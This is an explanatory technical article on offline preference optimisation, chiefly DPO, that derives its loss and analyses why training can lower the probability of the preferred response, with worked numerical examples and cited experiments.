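# How offline preference optimisation changes the likelihood of model responses

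## How a language model is trained on pairs of responses

Offline preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on a fixed set of response pairs. Each item contains a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. The model generates no new responses during training. Developers use these methods late in a model's development, usually once it can follow instructions, to make its answers more helpful, more accurate or safer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the standard method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and many later methods are variations on it.

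DPO widens the gap between the probabilities that the model gives to the better and worse responses. Often even the better response becomes less likely, and the gap widens only because the probability of the worse response falls faster. Understanding why requires knowing what the probability of a response is and where the DPO loss comes from.

### The probability of a whole response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole response is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. With x for the prompt, y for a response of T tokens and π for the model (the letter stands for "policy", a word from reinforcement learning),

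π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the response has three tokens, "It", "is" and "Paris". The model gives "It" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, "is" a probability of 0.8 after "It", and "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "It is". The probability of the whole response is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. (A real response also ends with a stop token, whose probability is included in the product.) The natural logarithms of the three probabilities are −0.693, −0.223 and −0.105. Their sum, −1.02, is the logarithm of 0.36 and is called the log-probability of the response.

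Researchers work with the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities because the product of their probabilities soon becomes too small for the 16-bit and 32-bit number formats common in training. A response of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a total probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹ but a log-probability of about −347. Differences between log-probabilities are also easy to interpret. A fall of 1 divides the probability by about 2.7, and a fall of 10 divides it by about 22,000.

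Each token adds zero or a negative number to a response's log-probability, so long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, whatever their quality. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so when training lowers the probability of one response, the total probability of the others must rise.

A model can score any text in this way, including text it would almost never write. Scoring a finished response takes a single pass through the network, whereas generating one normally takes a pass for every token. Much of the appeal of offline training comes from this difference in computation.

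### From pretraining to preference pairs

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by training the model on example responses. For a prompt x and a target response y, the SFT loss is −log π(y|x), so training directly increases the target's log-probability.

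SFT needs good responses to imitate and makes no use of bad ones. Rafailov and colleagues point out that people often find it easier to judge which of two responses is better than to write an expert one, and this is the original argument for training on preferences. The preference stage uses pairs made up of a preferred response, y⁺, and a rejected one, y⁻. (Many papers call y⁺ "chosen" and write y_w and y_l, for the winner and the loser.) In many recent pipelines, a stage of reinforcement learning (RL) follows, in which the model generates responses, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

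Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) ran the whole sequence on a 7-billion-parameter model in *WildTrace*, a study of whether outsiders can detect a model's training data. They used 2.15 million question-and-response examples for SFT, 260,000 preference pairs for DPO and 170,000 prompts for RL.

In early work, human labellers supplied the preferences. One dataset in the original DPO experiments holds 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two machine-written responses and a label showing which one a person preferred. Many developers now use a language model as the judge instead. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that others have since adapted. For each prompt, four models drawn at random from a pool each wrote a response. GPT-4o then rated every response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest mean rating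 became y⁺, and a random pick from those with lower means became y⁻. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a Swiss family of open models, describes a similar pipeline with a pool of 24 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters. This pipeline paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one and produced 245,898 pairs.

The order of training stages varies. The Apertus team, for example, put preference training after RL. The purpose of preference training has also broadened. Earlier work mainly used it to match human preferences and values, while *Olmo 3* (2025) treats it as a way to add capability beyond what SFT can provide.

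### Offline and online training, on-policy and off-policy data

The distinction between offline and online training is easy to confuse with the one between off-policy and on-policy data. Offline training uses a dataset that is complete before training starts, while online training keeps generating responses, scoring them and learning from them. On-policy data are sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy data come from other models or from people. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two distinctions in roughly this way, but usage elsewhere is looser. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that "online" and "offline" have no agreed definition in the field, and that some researchers count RL as offline if its reward model stays fixed.

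Offline training can use on-policy data, because a fixed dataset can contain the model's own samples. Among the Tülu 3 pairs that reuse prompts from SFT, 19,444 contain one response from the SFT model that preference training started from. In another 96,911 pairs, both responses come from other models. All of these pairs were ready before preference training began, so the training is offline even though part of the data is on-policy. The OLMo 2 developers sampled from development versions of their SFT models, so their data is only approximately on-policy (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025).

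Even if a fixed dataset was sampled from the model being trained, it is on-policy under a strict definition only at the start, because after the first few updates the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the responses. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) describes offline data from close to the starting model more favourably, as mimicking the first stage of an online algorithm.

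The DPO loss does not require a fixed dataset. The Apertus team also ran DPO online. For each batch of prompts, the current model wrote 8 or 12 responses per prompt, and a judge scored them. The team then paired the best and worst responses to each prompt and updated the model on these pairs with the DPO loss. Without a qualifier, "DPO" normally means the offline version.

### From preferences to a loss

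DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a reward model to the preference pairs and then uses RL to train the language model towards high reward. Rafailov and colleagues showed that training the language model directly on the pairs with a single loss can replace both steps.

The derivation starts from a model of how preferences arise. Assume that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x,y), its reward. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, converts two such scores into the probability that a judge prefers the first response to the second:

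P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = exp(r(x,y⁺)) / [exp(r(x,y⁺)) + exp(r(x,y⁻))] = σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged. The derivation below relies on this.

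Next comes the goal of the RL stage. RLHF looks for the model π that maximises

(average reward of the responses π generates) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, usually the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. The setting β (beta) controls how strongly training penalises moving away from the reference model. RLHF needs this penalty because a reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was fitted to, and because without the penalty the language model could end up producing only a handful of high-reward answers.

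This maximisation has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a minimisation, and for each prompt the quantity to minimise is the average, over responses from π, of

log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(x,y)/β

The last two terms together are minus the logarithm of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). These products do not add up to one across all responses. Dividing each by their total, Z(x), gives a proper probability distribution:

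π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of π*, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The log Z(x) term does not depend on π, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero only when π and π* are identical. So the optimal model is π*, which is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

In a simple example with only three possible responses and β = 1, Z(x) is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.2 × 7.39 = 2.79.

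| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 0.53 | +0.97 |

The optimal probability of C would be 0.80 with β at 0.5 and only 0.23 with β at 10. Response B is better than A but ends up slightly less likely than it began, because the larger share of the probability goes to C.

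For a real model Z(x) is out of reach, since the total runs over every possible response. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ responses of just three tokens. DPO gets round this by taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the reward:

r(x,y) = β · [log π*(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so β · log Z(x) is the same for both. It cancels because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. In the toy case, the log-probability of C rises by 0.97 and that of A falls by 1.03. The difference between these changes, 2.00, equals the difference between the two rewards and can be calculated without knowing Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues also prove that dropping the term loses no generality, provided the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. Rewards that differ only by an amount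 that depends on the prompt lead to the same preferences and the same optimal model.

What remains is to put the model in training, π_θ, in the place of π* and to adjust its parameters θ so that the recorded preferences become as probable as possible. Define the margin m of a pair as how much more the log-probability of y⁺ has changed since the reference model than that of y⁻:

m = [log π_θ(y⁺|x) − log π_ref(y⁺|x)] − [log π_θ(y⁻|x) − log π_ref(y⁻|x)]

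The DPO loss for the pair is then

−log σ(β · m)

and training minimises its average over the dataset. The product of β and the change in one response's log-probability is that response's implicit reward. It fills the role that the separate reward model has in RLHF, and any reader of the model's log-probabilities can compute it.

Before training, the model and the reference model are identical, so every margin is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of y⁺ by 2 and lowers that of y⁻ by 6. The margin is now 8, and with β = 0.1 the loss drops to about 0.37. The margin and loss would be the same if training had instead lowered the log-probability of y⁺ by 2 and that of y⁻ by 10.

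Values of β can't always be compared directly across papers. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. The offline run for the larger Apertus model used 25, but in a version of the loss that divides each log-probability by the length of the response. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports the reciprocal of β, so a larger number there gives the preferences more influence. Logged margins also differ, because some include β. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a popular training library, defines its reward metrics as already multiplied by β.

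### Why the method spread

DPO is attractive mostly for practical reasons. RLHF needs a separate reward model and samples responses from the language model throughout training. DPO needs only the log-probabilities of stored responses under two models, and its loss takes about a dozen lines of code. In the first experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO performed about as well as PPO, the usual RL algorithm in RLHF at the time, or better. Lambert and colleagues chose a length-normalised form of DPO for developing their data because it was simpler and faster than PPO.

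Developers can also easily share stored pairs. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training on a public preference dataset from the Olmo 3 project. OpenAI offers DPO through its fine-tuning interface, so customers can apply it to models whose weights they cannot see.

RLHF penalises moving away from the reference model by measuring the KL divergence on responses the model currently produces. DPO keeps this penalty only as the factor β on the margins of stored pairs. The two methods have the same optimum if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data are sufficient to determine the preference between any two responses. However, a real dataset usually has only one or a few pairs per prompt, and the DPO loss does not directly constrain the probability of any other response.

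## What one training step does to the two responses

Training lowers the DPO loss in many small steps. At each step, the optimiser computes the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss changes with each model parameter, and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The gradient has only a few parts, and they show why y⁺ need not become more likely.

### The DPO gradient and its weight

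For one pair with margin m, the gradient is

∇loss = −β · σ(−β · m) · [∇ log π_θ(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y⁻|x)]

The term ∇ log π_θ(y⁺|x) is the direction in which the log-probability of y⁺ rises fastest, and SFT on y⁺ would follow the same direction. The optimiser moves against the loss gradient, so this term pushes the log-probability of y⁺ up, while the term for y⁻ has the opposite sign and pushes the log-probability of y⁻ down. The reference model is frozen, so it has no term in the brackets and affects the step only through m.

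The factor in front, β · σ(−β · m), is the weight of the pair. With β = 0.1 it behaves as follows.

| Margin | Loss | Weight | Weight compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 2.127 | 0.088 | 176% |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.050 | 100% |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.012 | 24% |
| 40 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 4% |

Every pair starts with a margin of zero and therefore a weight of β/2. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives that the weight shrinks continuously as the margin grows, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly or barely ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version of the method without this weight can make the model degenerate. However, the weight never reaches zero, and no finite margin minimises the loss on a single pair.

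β also multiplies the whole gradient. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured the gradient at the start of training on a 4-billion-parameter model. Its size was proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range. With a plain optimiser and a fixed learning rate, a smaller β therefore means smaller first steps as well as a weaker nominal penalty on moving away from the reference model.

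The weight is the same for both responses, but an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters, so the outcome also depends on how sensitive each response's log-probability is to those parameters. If the optimiser adjusted the two log-probabilities directly, y⁺ would rise exactly as fast as y⁻ fell. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) instead treats the two probabilities as the adjustable quantities. The slope of the loss with respect to a probability is the weight divided by that probability, so if y⁻ is a thousand times less likely than y⁺, its slope is a thousand times steeper. The paper concludes that DPO then lowers y⁻ rapidly while hardly changing y⁺. Neither calculation accounts for how the log-probabilities depend on the parameters.

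### The loss fixes only the difference

The DPO loss on a pair depends on the two log-probabilities only through the margin. Suppose that β is again 0.1 and that both responses have a log-probability of −100 under the reference model, and compare three models that training might produce.

| Model | Change in y⁺ | Change in y⁻ | New log-probabilities | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | −10 | −90 and −110 | 20 | 0.127 |
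| B | 0 | −20 | −100 and −120 | 20 | 0.127 |
| C | −20 | −40 | −120 and −140 | 20 | 0.127 |

In each case the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.127. Model A makes y⁺ about 22,000 times as likely as it was originally, whereas model C makes it about 485 million times less likely. The loss does not distinguish the three models, and the pair has the same weight in the next step under all of them. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) pointed out early on that multiplying the probabilities of both responses by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged. Here, going from model A to model C multiplies both probabilities by e⁻³⁰.

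The loss does not determine the margin either unless β is known, because it depends only on the product of the two. A loss of 0.127 means a margin of 20 at β = 0.1 but 200 at β = 0.01. Kruzhilov shows runs with different β that have nearly the same loss curves, although their KL divergences from the reference model differ several-fold.

Real runs can also reach similar margins through different changes in the two log-probabilities. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained a 410-million-parameter model with several losses on 5,000 pairs of dialogue responses. Standard DPO lowered the log-probability of y⁺ by 11.90 and that of y⁻ by 26.35, giving a margin of 14.45. Two other losses each gave a margin of 8.48, but the log-probability of y⁺ fell by 0.95 under one and rose by 1.17 under the other.

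D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, describe three possible outcomes: the likelihood of y⁺ rises and that of y⁻ falls, both rise but y⁺ rises more, or both fall but y⁻ falls more. Rafailov and colleagues originally described the gradient as producing the first outcome. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues add that a rise in y⁺ is not always desirable. If y⁺ deserves 8 out of 10, y⁻ deserves 6 and the model's usual answers deserve 9, making y⁺ more likely could make the model worse.

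### If every response had its own logit

The loss allows all three outcomes, so something else must determine which one occurs. The simplest case to work through is a model with only four possible responses and one adjustable number, or logit, for each. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Raising one logit raises the probability of its response and lowers those of all the others.

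Here a DPO step raises the logit of y⁺ by a small amount ε, lowers that of y⁻ by ε and leaves the other two unchanged. Each log-probability then changes by the change in its own logit minus the probability-weighted average change across all logits. If y⁺ has probability 0.3 and y⁻ has probability 0.2, this average is 0.3ε − 0.2ε = 0.1ε.

| Response | Probability | Change in logit | Change in log-probability | Change in probability |
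|---|---|---|---|---|
| y⁺ | 0.3 | +ε | +0.9ε | +0.27ε |
| y⁻ | 0.2 | −ε | −1.1ε | −0.22ε |
| Third | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1ε | −0.04ε |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1ε | −0.01ε |

The changes in probability add up to zero. For any starting probabilities, the log-probability of y⁺ changes by ε times (1 − probability of y⁺ + probability of y⁻). This is always positive, so the probability of y⁺ rises at every step, and continued training on this pair alone would take it towards 1. The softmax by itself therefore cannot lower the probability of y⁺ when a model trains on a single pair.

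A language model can come close to this case. Its logit for a token is the inner product of a hidden state, which summarises the text so far, and that token's output vector. (An inner product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results.) If each response is a single token and only the output vectors are trainable, every logit can move independently. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) prove that the probability of y⁺ rises and that of y⁻ falls in this setting if the model starts with its probability spread evenly over some number of tokens.

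### When the responses share parameters

In full training, the same parameters determine the probability of every response, so a change that makes y⁻ less likely can also make y⁺ less likely. Whether it does depends on how the gradients for the two responses are related.

Write g⁺ for ∇ log π_θ(y⁺|x) and g⁻ for ∇ log π_θ(y⁻|x). A plain gradient step moves the parameters by C · (g⁺ − g⁻), where C is the learning rate times the weight of the pair. To first order, meaning for a step small enough that curvature does not matter, the log-probabilities change as follows:

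change in y⁺ ≈ C · (‖g⁺‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩)

change in y⁻ ≈ C · (⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁻‖²)

Here ‖g‖² is the squared norm (squared length) of a gradient, and ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is the inner product of the two gradients. The inner product is positive when parameter changes that make one response more likely tend to make the other more likely too. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the margin, C · ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative. The step therefore widens the margin as intended, but y⁺ becomes more likely only if the squared norm of its own gradient exceeds the inner product. Yuan and colleagues call this dependence of each response on the other's gradient "gradient entanglement".

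*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the change in y⁺'s likelihood as self-reinforcement, the ‖g⁺‖² term, opposed by a drag from the update aimed at y⁻. DPO gives the two terms equal weight, so the result depends only on the gradients. Some illustrative values show all three outcomes. The cosine measures how closely two gradients point in the same direction, and the inner product is the cosine times both norms.

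| Norm of g⁺ | Norm of g⁻ | Cosine | Inner product | Change in y⁺ | Change in y⁻ | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.2C | −3.2C | +3.4C |
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.6C | −2.4C | +1.8C |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | +2.4C | +0.6C | +1.8C |

To first order, the step lowers the likelihood of y⁺ only if g⁻ is longer than g⁺ and fairly well aligned with it. If the two gradients have equal norms, their inner product cannot exceed either squared norm, so the likelihood cannot fall however closely their directions match. With a cosine of 0.8, the likelihood falls once g⁻ is more than 1.25 times as long as g⁺. With a cosine of 0.95, a ratio of about 1.05 is enough.

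Both conditions seem to be common. Chen and colleagues found that the cosine is typically positive during fine-tuning, and Yuan and colleagues observed that g⁻ often has the larger norm. One possible reason is that a response's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so, as Yuan and colleagues note, a large difference in length can make one norm much larger than the other. Another is that unlikely tokens tend to have larger gradients. In the four-response example, the squared norms are 0.70 for y⁺ and 0.90 for y⁻, which is less likely. As training makes y⁻ even less likely, its gradient can therefore grow relative to that of y⁺.

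Yuan and colleagues tested the condition by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of short statements. When the two responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the cosine soon became negative and the likelihood of y⁺ rose. When both responses continued with identical words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the cosine was positive and the likelihood of y⁺ fell. It fell further when the continuation was longer. DPO also lowered the likelihood of both responses when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts.

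The probability of y⁺ can still fall when each response is a single token. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (*Unintentional Unalignment*, 2024) trained three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses. The probability of y⁺ dropped by at least 0.21 in every run. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, on average over ten prompts. Unlike in the proof by Yuan and colleagues, the hidden states could change, and a change in a hidden state moves the logits of all tokens at once. How far the probability of y⁺ falls then depends partly on how similar the two tokens' output vectors are.

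The condition describes one small step on one pair. *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (2026) notes that training in batches and using AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the update for each parameter, both change the step. In a batch, the log-probability of y⁺ also depends on the gradients of all the other pairs, so it can fall even if its own pair meets the condition. The same paper applies the calculation to single tokens and shows that one token of y⁺ can lose probability while the margin grows. The condition therefore explains the direction of a change better than it predicts the size of the change over a whole run.

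### Two limits that hold even for ideal training

Removing the interference between gradients would not guarantee that y⁺ rises, because the model that DPO aims for does not make every preferred response more likely. The formula for the optimal model π* gives

log π*(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) = r(x,y)/β − log Z(x)

A response therefore gains probability at the optimum only if its reward exceeds β · log Z(x). This threshold lies between the average reward of the reference model's responses and the highest reward available. A preference label records only that y⁺ has a higher reward than y⁻, and both can be on the same side of the threshold.

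In the earlier example with three responses, the threshold at β = 1 is 1.03, so response B, with a reward of 1, is just below it. On a pair in which B is preferred to A, perfect training would produce exactly the right margin but make both responses less likely.

The threshold rises as β gets smaller, because a weaker penalty lets the model concentrate its probability on the best responses. The results for B, which starts at 0.30, are below.

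| β | Threshold | Optimal probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.16 |

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) shows how high the threshold can be. The method defines a response's reward by its rank among the reference model's responses, so the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and Z(x) has an exact formula, β · (e^(1/β) − 1). With β = 0.01, only the top 5% of responses should gain probability, and with β = 0.001 only the top 1%. These percentages do not carry over directly to DPO, whose rewards are spread differently, but there too only a small share of responses should gain probability when β is small compared with the differences in reward.

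The other limit applies to any trained model, whether or not it is optimal and whatever loss produced it. Sample responses from the reference model and average the changes in their log-probabilities:

average of [log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

Unlike the RLHF penalty, this KL divergence averages over the reference model's responses. Because the divergence is never negative, the average change in log-probability is never positive, and it is negative whenever the two models differ. In the three-response example at β = 1, the average change is 0.5 × (−1.03) + 0.3 × (−0.03) + 0.2 × 0.97, or about −0.33.

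*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity to explain why the log-probability of y⁺ often falls. Developers commonly run SFT on the preferred responses before DPO, and the original DPO paper recommends this when no SFT model is available. If the reference model has learned to produce responses like y⁺, then the preferred responses resemble samples from it, and their average log-probability has to fall as the trained model moves away from the reference. The paper's experiments on Reddit summaries, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, fit this account. When SFT came first, the implicit rewards of both responses declined. Without SFT, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and that of y⁺ stayed above zero.

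The argument is weaker if both responses are sampled from the reference model and a judge labels them afterwards, because only the average log-likelihood across y⁺ and y⁻ has to fall. The average change in the log-likelihood of y⁺ equals half the average margin, minus the KL divergence. With an average margin of 20, y⁺ therefore still becomes more likely on average if the divergence is below 10.

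Strictly, the identity applies to fresh samples. A model can raise the probability of the responses it trained on while similar responses become less likely, just as the probability of y⁺ rose in the four-response example. SFT doesn't explain every case either, because Razin and colleagues also found that y⁺ lost probability in base models that had not gone through SFT.

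## Why the preferred response can become less likely

Razin and colleagues named the fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement". By their definition, displacement has occurred if training has reduced the preference loss but also lowered the average log-probability of y⁺ over the training pairs. They use the same term for a single pair whose y⁺ has become less likely. Because the main definition concerns an average, y⁺ can become more likely in many pairs of a dataset that shows displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) uses "probability displacement" for a stronger effect, DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses to zero.

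Any probability that y⁺ loses goes to other responses. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the responses that gain are as good as y⁺, for example because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite. The harm depends largely on the task. A request for a recipe has many good answers, and Razin and colleagues take DPO's success in general instruction-following as a sign that displacement is often benign there. Almost any displacement does harm on a mathematics problem, because few answers are correct.

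The preferred response can also become less likely on pairs outside the training set. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after DPO on test pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which several language models answered each prompt and GPT-4 chose between the answers. On average, both the preferred and the rejected responses became less likely after DPO.

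### Pairs that differ in only a few tokens

*Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) gave the first explanation and proposed a modified loss, DPO-Positive, to prevent the fall. The paper found that y⁺ lost probability when the two responses had a small edit distance, meaning that a few token insertions, deletions or substitutions would turn one into the other. For example, two worked solutions might be identical except for one wrong number in the middle of y⁻.

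Yuan and colleagues analysed one DPO step in this case token by token, under the same assumptions. Before the differing token, both responses have the same tokens after the same text, so the upward and downward pushes cancel and the probabilities of these tokens don't change. At the differing token, the preceding text is still the same, and the token in y⁺ gains probability. After it, the two responses again contain the same tokens, but these follow different text, and y⁺ loses probability on them.

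This drop in likelihood assumes that the model gives each later token a higher probability in y⁺ than in y⁻. Suppose the next shared token has a probability of 0.9 in y⁺ and 0.6 in y⁻, and a single alternative token has the remaining probability. The change to the shared token's logit is proportional to one minus its probability, so y⁺ raises the logit by 0.1ε and y⁻ lowers it by 0.4ε. If the logits at the two positions move together, the shared token's logit changes by −0.3ε and the alternative's by +0.3ε. The log-probability of the shared token in y⁺ then falls by 0.06ε.

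At the differing token, y⁺ gains 0.8ε if the two competing tokens start with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. Fourteen later tokens like the one above would outweigh this gain. This fits the GPT-2 experiments, in which longer identical endings produced larger falls. In another version of those experiments, the responses had identical words before and after "positive" or "negative". The gradients for "positive" and "negative" had a negative inner product, while the gradients for some of the identical words had a cosine similarity close to 1.

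The assumption may not hold. If the model assigns a higher probability to the shared token after the text of y⁻ than after the text of y⁺, the same arithmetic shows that the token becomes more likely in y⁺.

The cancellation before the differing token can also be a drawback, because DPO does not directly raise the probability of the earlier tokens even if SFT has left it low. *TAB-PO* (2026) proposes a method for structured outputs, where the preference depends on only a few tokens.

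Near-identical pairs occur in real data. Yang and colleagues found an UltraFeedback pair in which both responses are the single word "Female", and another that pairs "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" with "Dan got coke out of the cooler". Using Llama-3-8B after SFT, they also measured the inner product of the two responses' gradients on the UltraFeedback test set and found it was positive in 71.4% of pairs. For the likelihood of y⁺ to fall, the gradient for y⁻ must also be large enough, so this should happen in a smaller share of pairs.

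### A fall without shared tokens

Shared tokens cannot be the whole explanation, because changes in the hidden state can lower y⁺ even when each response is a single token.

Suppose a model has only three possible answers, and a developer trains it to prefer "No" to "Never". For simplicity, training can change the hidden state but not the output vectors. The hidden state then moves in the direction that most increases the logit of "No" relative to that of "Never". This direction is the output vector of "No" minus that of "Never", or (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1). A small step ε in this direction has the following effects.

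| Answer | Output vector | Probability | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (y⁺) | (1, 0) | 0.7 | 0 | −0.1ε |
| Never (y⁻) | (1, 1) | 0.1 | −ε | −1.1ε |
| Yes | (0, −1) | 0.2 | +ε | +0.9ε |

"No" and "Never" have the same first coordinate, so they differ only in the second. Moving along that difference leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" and raises that of "Yes". The probability-weighted average of these changes is −0.1ε + 0.2ε = 0.1ε, and subtracting it from each change gives the last column. Training on "No over Never" therefore makes "Yes" more likely.

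The direction stays the same as long as the output vectors do, so further training makes the result worse even though the loss keeps falling.

| Margin | No | Never | Yes | DPO loss (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.644 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.001 | 0.85 | 0.554 |

Razin and colleagues derive the general rule for a single pair of one-token responses. Let w⁺ and w⁻ be the output vectors of the two tokens, p⁺ and p⁻ their probabilities, and h the hidden state. In the limit of very small steps, the log-probability of y⁺ changes at a rate proportional to

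(1 − p⁺)‖w⁺‖² + p⁻‖w⁻‖² + (1 − p⁺ + p⁻)‖h‖²
− (1 − p⁺ + p⁻)⟨w⁺, w⁻⟩ − Σ p_z ⟨w_z, w⁺ − w⁻⟩

where the sum runs over every other token z. The terms on the first line are never negative, so they can only push y⁺ up. On the second line, the inner product ⟨w⁺, w⁻⟩ pushes y⁺ down if the two output vectors point in similar directions. The sum pushes y⁺ down if likely alternatives have output vectors that point the same way as w⁺ − w⁻, because those alternatives then gain and compete with y⁺.

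The example has no ‖h‖² term, because that term arises only when the output vectors are trained. The other terms give 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.2 = −0.1, as in the table. The probabilities in the example imply a hidden state of about (3.2, −1.9), with a squared length of 14. If the output vectors learned at the same rate as the hidden state, the missing term would add 5.6 and "No" would become more likely. The theorem identifies what lowers the likelihood of y⁺, but whether that likelihood falls overall depends on the sizes of all the terms.

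At the other extreme, if training on one such pair changes only the output vectors and leaves the hidden state fixed, it cannot lower the probability of y⁺, as in the four-response example. Razin and colleagues cite this result to argue that the squeezing effect, in which probability shifts towards the model's most likely output, does not fully explain displacement.

A companion theorem describes which tokens gain probability. The log-probability of any other token z changes in proportion to ⟨w_z, w⁺ − w⁻⟩, plus an amount that is the same for all such tokens. The vector w⁺ − w⁻ has one component along w⁺ and another perpendicular to it. Directions among output vectors tend to encode meaning, so a large perpendicular component can favour tokens that are unrelated to y⁺ or opposite to it. In the "No over Never" example, w⁺ − w⁻ is entirely perpendicular to the vector for "No".

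### Experiments with one prompt and one token

In their single-token experiments, Razin and colleagues gave each model a statement and asked whether it was something the model would say. They first ran SFT on 1,000 such prompts, then trained each model using DPO with β = 0.1 for 100 steps on a single prompt. They repeated this for up to ten prompts per setting and discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step. The probabilities below are averages over the remaining runs.

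| Model | Training preference | Largest fall in y⁺ | Tokens that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another form of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
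| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The other forms differ only in capitalisation or a leading space, which makes them separate tokens. The largest fall, in Llama-3-8B, was harmless because probability moved from "Yes" to "yes". Tokens with a different meaning became more likely only in the settings where y⁺ and y⁻ had similar meanings.

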